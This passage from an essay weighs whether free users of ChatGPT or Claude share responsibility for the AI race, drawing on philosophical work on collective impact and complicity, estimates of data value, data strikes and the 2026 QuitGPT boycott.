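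These cookies are separate from the ads inside ChatGPT. MediaPost's *OpenAI To 'Promote' Own Products Via Your Browser Cookies* reports that OpenAI's privacy policy lets it use data about people on the Free and Go plans to personalise those ads and measure how well they work.

Free users can also become more valuable as they form a habit. Six months after signing up, people use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work, according to TechSpot. Some may then ask their employers to buy it. Even if few do, this could matter because business contracts are large. If one free user in 10,000 brought OpenAI a contract worth $5,000 a year, the revenue would average 50 cents a year per free user.

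OpenAI evidently still expects the free plan to be worth having. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in early December that revenue had replaced the number of users as the company's main measure. He said the free and cheap plans would stay, but that OpenAI would sometimes build new features first for people who could pay.

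Someone who will never pay for ChatGPT or recommend it at work brings in none of this later revenue. Many people who worry about helping the race fit this description, so the average probably overstates their value to OpenAI.

Anthropic shows no advertising, so someone who uses Claude for free and never pays is almost certainly a small net expense to the company, apart from any value in their data or in a larger user count. Anthropic has to recover the cost of its free plan from people who later subscribe or bring Claude to work. If a free user cost $2 a year and a subscriber were worth $80, one free user in 40 would have to subscribe each year to cover the cost of the rest.

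### Running up the bill on purpose

If someone tried to waste OpenAI's money by requesting 100 pointless stories a day, each 2,000 tokens long, a year's worth would cost about $37 at GPT-6 Luna's prices.

A million people doing the same would cost OpenAI $37 million a year. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company expected to burn through $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030. A year of the campaign would cost OpenAI about as much as it expected to burn through in six hours, on average.

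A determined user could try to ask for much more, but OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says unlimited chats are "subject to abuse guardrails". Images and file uploads, which could cost more than text, have their own limits. Free users also can't choose an expensive model in ordinary chats. As of July 2026, though, they could use GPT-5.6 Terra in ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to OpenAI. Terra cost developers ten times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna.

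The campaign would benefit OpenAI beyond raising its user count, because advertisers could still pay to reach the campaign's members. If members left training on, OpenAI could also train on their chats, though it would probably discard most of the stories.

If enough people joined to make the cost noticeable, OpenAI could bring back the message limits it removed in August. That would stop most of the waste and cost the company little, but ordinary free users would get fewer chats.

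## Whether one user's part matters, alone or with others

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. Many people conclude that one person's quitting changes nothing, so staying can't be wrong. Philosophers have long debated this reasoning, usually with examples such as voting, pollution and eating meat, where one person's choice seems to make no difference but everyone's choices together have a very large effect.

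### A small chance of a large effect

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that an act that very probably changes nothing may still have a small chance of changing a great deal. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in every 25 triggers a new crate, and the farm raises and kills 25 more birds. A customer who does not know how many chickens the butcher has sold that day should reason as follows:

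expected effect = (1/25) × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate makes no difference. If the butcher ordered 1,000 chickens at a time, each customer would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting all 1,000. Kagan concludes that someone who judges acts by their consequences should count each purchase as making one more chicken suffer, which is also the average effect of all the purchases.

The same reasoning could apply to a free chatbot. Suppose investors gave a lab an extra $1 million each time its weekly users rose by a million. One more user would have a one-in-a-million chance of bringing in that money, so the expected amount would be $1.

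Kagan finds another kind of case harder. A thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to feel, so no single switch seems to cause any pain, but together they cause agony. Training data can be similar. On the invented figures used earlier, losing one user out of a billion delayed a lab's next model by about a quarter of a millisecond, which is too little time for a safety researcher to do anything useful. Someone who follows Kagan could answer that delays have triggers too. Very rarely, a quarter of a millisecond might make a test miss a deadline, and that might delay a release by a day.

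### How slack absorbs one person's choice

Kagan's calculation works only if the chance of triggering an effect is about as large as he assumes. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that this chance is often far smaller, because we usually know something about how the system works.

His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer knows that sales are nowhere near 18,000. If monthly sales followed a bell curve around 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500, one purchase would have about a 1 in 80 billion chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts. The expected effect would be 0.00000006 of a shirt. On Kagan's reasoning, the chance might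 seem to be 1 in 5,000.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack. Shops throw meat away, wholesalers sell some of it for dog food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by how much land and money they have. Each stage absorbs small changes in demand before they reach the farm. He makes the same point about electricity. Turning off a light changes the load on the grid so little that the change disappears when the power company adds up its meters.

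Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept the T-shirt example but deny that chicken farming works the same way. Economists have estimated that if Americans bought a million more chickens, scattered across the country over a week, farmers would raise about 760,000 more, an average of 0.76 per purchase. Some purchases may have a much smaller effect, but then others must have a larger one, and a shopper seldom has reason to think that their own purchase has less effect than average.

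They also test an example by the philosopher Andrew Chignell, in which a restaurant chain's monthly order has not changed for ten years. They calculate that even then, buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches causes more than 0.08 of a chicken. A change in the order is unlikely after ten steady years, but that is only 120 months of evidence. The bell curve above gives a much smaller answer because, under it, large changes in sales are practically impossible.

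### Thresholds in data and user counts

Even without any slack, Kagan's average effect overestimates what one more user's conversations add, because each additional chat is worth less than the one before. In the butcher example, every crate holds the same number of chickens. On the two illustrative curves for the value of data, one more user adds only a tenth of the average in one case and half in the other.

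The method of Isaacs and colleagues gives a better estimate because it starts from a change near the present number of users. On the flatter curve, losing a million users out of a billion reduces the value of a lab's data by about 0.01%, or one ten-billionth per user. Labs also discard most chats, so they have data to spare.

User counts look more like the butcher's crates, because OpenAI usually publishes round numbers and investors may react to "one billion" more than to 990 million. But while ChatGPT is growing, a missing user only delays the milestone. Between late February and early December 2026 it gained around a million weekly users a day, so one fewer user would have delayed its passing a billion by about a twelfth of a second. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky discusses a similar argument by Budolfson about greenhouse gases. If one driver stays at home, everyone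 else's emissions still cross any dangerous threshold an instant later.

Nefsky points out an exception. If emissions peaked exactly at a threshold, each drive that helped to reach it would have made a difference. ChatGPT's users will also peak at some number. If nobody can predict that number, one missing user has roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of leaving the peak just short of the next multiple of 100 million. If reaching that milestone would have added $1 billion to OpenAI's valuation, the expected loss is $10 of valuation, and OpenAI would raise only a small part of that in cash. The $10 is probably an overestimate, because investors would see how close the count had come.

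Rankings can also act as thresholds, and one person is more likely to change a ranking when the race is close. Suppose two chatbots are competing for first place in an app store, and either could lead by up to 50,000 daily downloads, with every gap equally likely. One download then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding first place. If first place brought 10,000 extra downloads, the expected effect of that one download would be a tenth of an extra download. If one app led by several million, the chance would be practically zero.

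These estimates suggest that one user's expected effect is small but probably not zero. A critic of the AI race who thinks ordinary use is wrong because of its consequences has to show that this effect outweighs the value of a useful reply. Others think responsibility doesn't depend on such a calculation.

### Taking part in what others do

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for harm they could not have prevented. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes a case he uses, the 1945 firebombing of Dresden, in which about a thousand Allied planes killed thousands of civilians. Levine explains that the same number would have died if only 999 planes had flown, so each of the 8,000 or so crewmen could say that he made no difference. Kutz holds them accountable anyway, because they intentionally took part. He thinks a person is accountable for what a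 group does together "independently of the actual difference I make".

An engineer who trains frontier models clearly takes part in a lab's work. Levine gives the example of someone who chooses to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills people, which suggests that an investor in Anthropic might take part too. The woman planning packed lunches is a much weaker case, because she wants a meal plan and has not joined any project to build more capable AI.

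Kutz (2010), in *Problematic Accountability*, recognises this difficulty. He contrasts the bomber crews with people who pollute as they go about their separate lives. The polluters together cause serious harm, but they don't intend to take part in a shared act, so his usual grounds for holding people accountable don't apply. Most free users are closer to the polluters, though someone who leaves training on because they want the lab's next model to be better is closer to the crews.

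The law draws similar distinctions for accomplices to crimes. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, gives the example of someone who hands a burglar a spare set of tools in case the first set breaks. The helper is an accomplice even if the burglar never uses the spare set. In Britain, knowing that the act would tend to assist the crime can be enough to make the helper an accomplice, whereas most American courts require that the helper wanted the crime to succeed. The comparison shows why a user's purpose might matter, although training an AI model is not a crime. A free user may know that a lab trains on their chats without caring whether the lab succeeds.

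In *Complicity and causality*, Gardner argues that no one can be complicit without making a difference, and that accomplices make one through what the main wrongdoer does. His disagreement with Kutz matters if a lab's filters discard a user's chat. If the chat had no effect on the lab, it could not make the user complicit on Gardner's view, but on Kutz's the user could still be accountable if they had meant to help build the model.

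### Helping without being decisive

The philosopher Julia Nefsky tries to explain how an act can be useful even if it doesn't change the outcome. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, uses the example of voting. People who vote in a large election often think they are helping their candidate to win, without imagining that the result will turn on their ballot. She thinks they are right. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out her conditions. An act of a certain kind can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts:

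1. The outcome might fail to happen at least partly because too few people act in that way.
2. The outcome might happen at least partly because enough people do.

Asker uses the example of a ship that is taking on water to illustrate the limits of helping. The passengers are bailing with buckets, but automatic pumps would save the ship even if they didn't. If the passengers clear enough water before the pumps start, each bucketful is part of what saves the ship. But a bucketful still doesn't help in Nefsky's sense, because the ship was never going to sink.

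Whether a free user helps a lab build a more capable model therefore depends on what the lab could do without its users. If contractors and synthetic data would fill any gap, the users' contributions make no difference to the model's capabilities. If the lab needs a steady supply of real users' reactions that it can't get elsewhere, each user may be helping, even though losing any one of them would not hold the lab back. Likewise, quitting can help to slow a lab only if enough people might quit to have that effect.

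Even then, Nefsky does not think that every such act is wrong. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives a large car for fun most Sundays and often flies away for the weekend, with Ms Green, who lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Lavish's drives may produce as much carbon dioxide, and as much pleasure, as one of Green's. If drives are judged by their expected harm, then both must be wrong or neither. Nefsky prefers what Kant called an imperfect duty, which requires people to hold back often enough, but not every time, so Lavish fails in this duty while Green does not.

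For free AI use, this would mean judging a person's habits instead of one chat. Someone who thinks the AI race is dangerous but spends hours a day generating jokes would bear more responsibility than someone who asks for a lunch plan once a week. That fits the advice from some critics of the race to use chatbots as little as possible if giving them up is too hard.

Nefsky wants the reason to help to be strong enough that a little pleasure or convenience can't easily outweigh it, and to apply across the whole range of cases people worry about. Asker argues that Nefsky's account can't meet both requirements. The objection is especially relevant to chatbots, since convenience is most of what a casual user would give up.

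### Knowledge, defaults and ratings

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. They define it as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrongdoing that has, or could have, a causal effect. An act that could never have had any effect may still be bad in some other way, but it isn't complicity. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their measure of blame as a formula:

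blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people acted voluntarily and whether they knew, or should have known, that they were contributing and that what they contributed to was wrong. Contribution depends mainly on how essential the act was and how close it came to the harm. Shared purpose is how far someone wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

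The table applies the formula to four users. Purely for illustration, it assumes that a lab is doing something seriously wrong, with a badness of 1, and that a typical user's contribution is one billionth.

| User | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not reasonably have known about training | 0 | 1 billionth | 0 | 0 |
| Knows, and leaves training on out of laziness | 1 | 1 billionth | 0 | 1 billionth |
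| Knows, and rates many replies | 1 | 2 billionths | 0 | 2 billionths |
| Knows, and wants the lab to win at any cost | 1 | 1 billionth | 0.5 | Just over 0.5 |

Under the formula, the enthusiast is 500 million times as blameworthy as the lazy user, although both supply the same data. This is hard to believe, so the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. The formula is more useful for identifying which facts could change the verdict.

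A user's responsibility depends partly on what they know. Someone who has never heard of the training setting may give OpenAI the same chat as someone who has read every policy, but is much less responsible for doing so. Whether they should have known is debatable, given how hard the rules are to find. Someone who already fears the AI race and knows that labs train on chats has a better reason to take a minute to find the setting.

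People who pressed "Accept" in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up without noticing the training switch, which was on by default, had hardly chosen to help, but Anthropic could still use their chats. In such cases, more of the responsibility belongs to the company that designed the pop-up. If those people later learn what they agreed to and leave the setting on, their contribution becomes more deliberate.

Rating a reply is a more active choice than leaving a default alone, but people may not know what they are choosing. The mother pressed the thumbs-up because she liked the plan, and she probably didn't realise that this could release the whole chat for training. If she opts out but keeps rating replies after learning about the exception, it becomes harder to say that she is withholding her data.

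Pressure also affects how much blame someone deserves. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but Lepora and Goodin would not blame her. An employee whose manager insists on ChatGPT is under far less pressure than the teller, but still has less choice than someone using it at home.

None of this applies if the lab is doing nothing wrong, because complicity requires wrongdoing. Lepora and Goodin also allow that a contribution can be justified as the lesser evil, though they insist it remains an evil. A safety researcher who accepts the case against the labs could justify using Claude in this way if the research did enough good.

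### What people express by opting out

Someone can opt out to avoid taking part, even if losing their data makes no difference to the lab. This makes most sense on a view like Kutz's, because the person is refusing to join in training the next model. Opting out would not satisfy someone who objects to any association with the lab, since they would still be using its product.

Opting out communicates very little to anyone else. Nefsky considers whether people send a political signal by using less energy, and thinks governments are unlikely to notice. She agrees with the philosopher Garrett Cullity that joining a campaign can send such a signal but quietly turning off the lights does not. But she allows that a friend who sees environmentally friendly products in someone's home might start buying them.

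Opting out of training is even less visible than choosing what to buy in a shop. Friends can't see it, and the lab sees only that an account has changed a setting, not whether the person was worried about privacy, a work secret or human extinction. People who want to express an objection to the AI race have to tell someone why they opted out, perhaps the company or their elected representative.

### Data strikes

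If one person's data is worth almost nothing to a lab, the obvious response is to act with others. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulates what happens when many users withhold their data from a recommender system, the software that suggests films or products. These systems depend heavily on their users because they predict what one person will like from what similar people have liked.

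Vincent and colleagues simulated strikes under a wide range of conditions and examined how they could add to the effect of an ordinary boycott. Customers who leave a film service and delete their ratings withhold their money, as in any boycott, but also make the recommendations worse for those who stay. The team concluded that strikes can be effective and that this gives users more power over technology companies than over other companies. They also warned organisers about difficult trade-offs.

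Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* reported that seriously damaging Netflix's recommendations would take about 30% of its users, or around 55 million people at the time. The same share of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 360 million.

Even a strike on that scale would probably damage a chatbot less. Ratings make up much of what a recommender system learns from, whereas a language model also learns from books, websites, code, paid experts and other models. On the two illustrative curves, losing 30% of users would reduce the value of a lab's user data by between 3.5% and 16%, and user data is only part of what the lab trains on. The Chatbot Arena experiment described earlier is some evidence that conversation data matters to language models, but it did not simulate users leaving.

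Timing also limits a strike, because a lab can keep using a finished model that learned from the strikers' data before they left. In their later work on data leverage, Vincent and colleagues point out that a strike's effect depends on how far the law can make companies retrain or delete such models. They are more optimistic about organising strikes, since online protests have succeeded without central leaders. A strike against a chatbot could spread through a hashtag, but its organisers would still struggle to tell how many people had joined.

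### What QuitGPT achieved

QuitGPT, the boycott Rutger Bregman supported, is the largest test so far of whether users acting together can put pressure on an AI lab. It began in January 2026 and grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon. On 3 March, demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The company's chief executive said the contract included "technical safeguards" against abuse, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

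That week QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants. FOX 13 reports that the total included people who had cancelled a subscription, only promised to stop using ChatGPT, or shared news of the boycott. Someone could count as a participant and still use ChatGPT every day. The campaign's later claim of four million had the same weakness.

App data is better evidence that people acted. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% after the Pentagon deal, while downloads fell by 13%. One-star reviews rose by 775% in a single day. These percentages don't show how many people left. If 20,000 Americans normally deleted the app each day, a 295% rise would mean 79,000 deletions a day. Deleting the app also leaves the account open, and some people may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser.

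Alberto estimates that if ten million people left in a much larger boycott, and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about 500,000 subscribers and $10 million a month. The lost revenue over a year would be about 0.4% of the $30 billion the company was then aiming for. Ten million people were about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

The loss of data would have been smaller still, even if all four million of QuitGPT's claimed participants, out of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, had stopped using it for good. If all user data together brought OpenAI's next model forward by 30 days, as in the earlier example, losing these participants' data would delay it by 14 minutes on the flatter curve and a little over an hour on the steeper one.

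Some campaigners hope for a tipping point after which everyone else follows. Alberto cites a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, who had groups of about 20 people agree on a convention and then added a minority who pushed for a different one. The minority failed when it made up less than a quarter of the group, but at a quarter the whole group switched, in one case because of a single extra person. A quarter of ChatGPT's users at the time of the boycott was 225 million people. Alberto cautions that the experiment was about social norms in small groups, and that the threshold for abandoning a product may be lower because switching is so easy. He still thinks a boycott would have to be vastly larger than QuitGPT to threaten ChatGPT.

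ChatGPT kept growing after the boycott, gaining about 300 million weekly users and roughly doubling its subscribers by December. Growth might have been faster without QuitGPT, but any difference was too small to see in those totals. ChatGPT had also been losing market share before the campaign became popular. Its share of daily chatbot users in the United States fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, mostly as Gemini, Grok and Claude improved or became better known.

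QuitGPT may have had effects that user counts don't measure. It gave people a reason to discuss OpenAI's politics, and it brought many of them to a competitor. Tom's Guide was still covering the campaign after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Bad publicity then could worry investors more than the lost subscriptions would, though OpenAI's later trouble raising money had more to do with its stalled revenue.

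### Moving from ChatGPT to Claude

Anthropic was the clearest winner from the boycott. Claude rose from outside the top hundred apps in Apple's American store to first place. Its downloads quadrupled in ten days, according to Alberto, and by early March it had 60% more free users than in January. This was a success for people who objected to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, because Anthropic had refused similar terms.

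For someone worried about the race, the move achieved much less. People who switched to Claude still gave a frontier lab their chats, unless they opted out, and still added to its user numbers. Some may not have left OpenAI, since by early 2026 one in five chatbot users had more than one such app, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023.

Switching could even increase the total amount labs learn from users. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) studied switching as a way to put pressure on a company. To estimate its effect, they simulated two companies, Large Co. and Small Co., and tracked how well their models performed as the amount of data each company held changed.

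Because of diminishing returns, such a move helps the smaller lab more than it hurts the larger one. Suppose ten million people leave a lab with 900 million users for one with 50 million, and the value of both labs' data follows the flatter curve. The larger lab loses 0.1% of the value of its user data, while the smaller one gains 1.8%. If both labs learn equally well from the same number of chats, the smaller lab's gain is about twelve times the larger lab's loss. This serves the aims of a boycotter who wants a stronger competitor to OpenAI, but not those of one who wants every lab to slow down.

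Switching has some offsetting effects. Free users who move from ChatGPT to Claude stop earning OpenAI advertising revenue and become a small expense to Anthropic. They may think Anthropic is more careful and that the world would be safer if it were ahead, but a more popular Claude could prompt OpenAI to release models sooner.

A person who wants to stop contributing to the AI race altogether has to replace some chats with something other than a frontier lab's product. A cookbook could replace chats about packed lunches, for example. The choice is harder for people who depend on a chatbot for their work. If they switch to Claude, they should at least turn off training there too, because Anthropic's smaller user base may make each person's data worth more.
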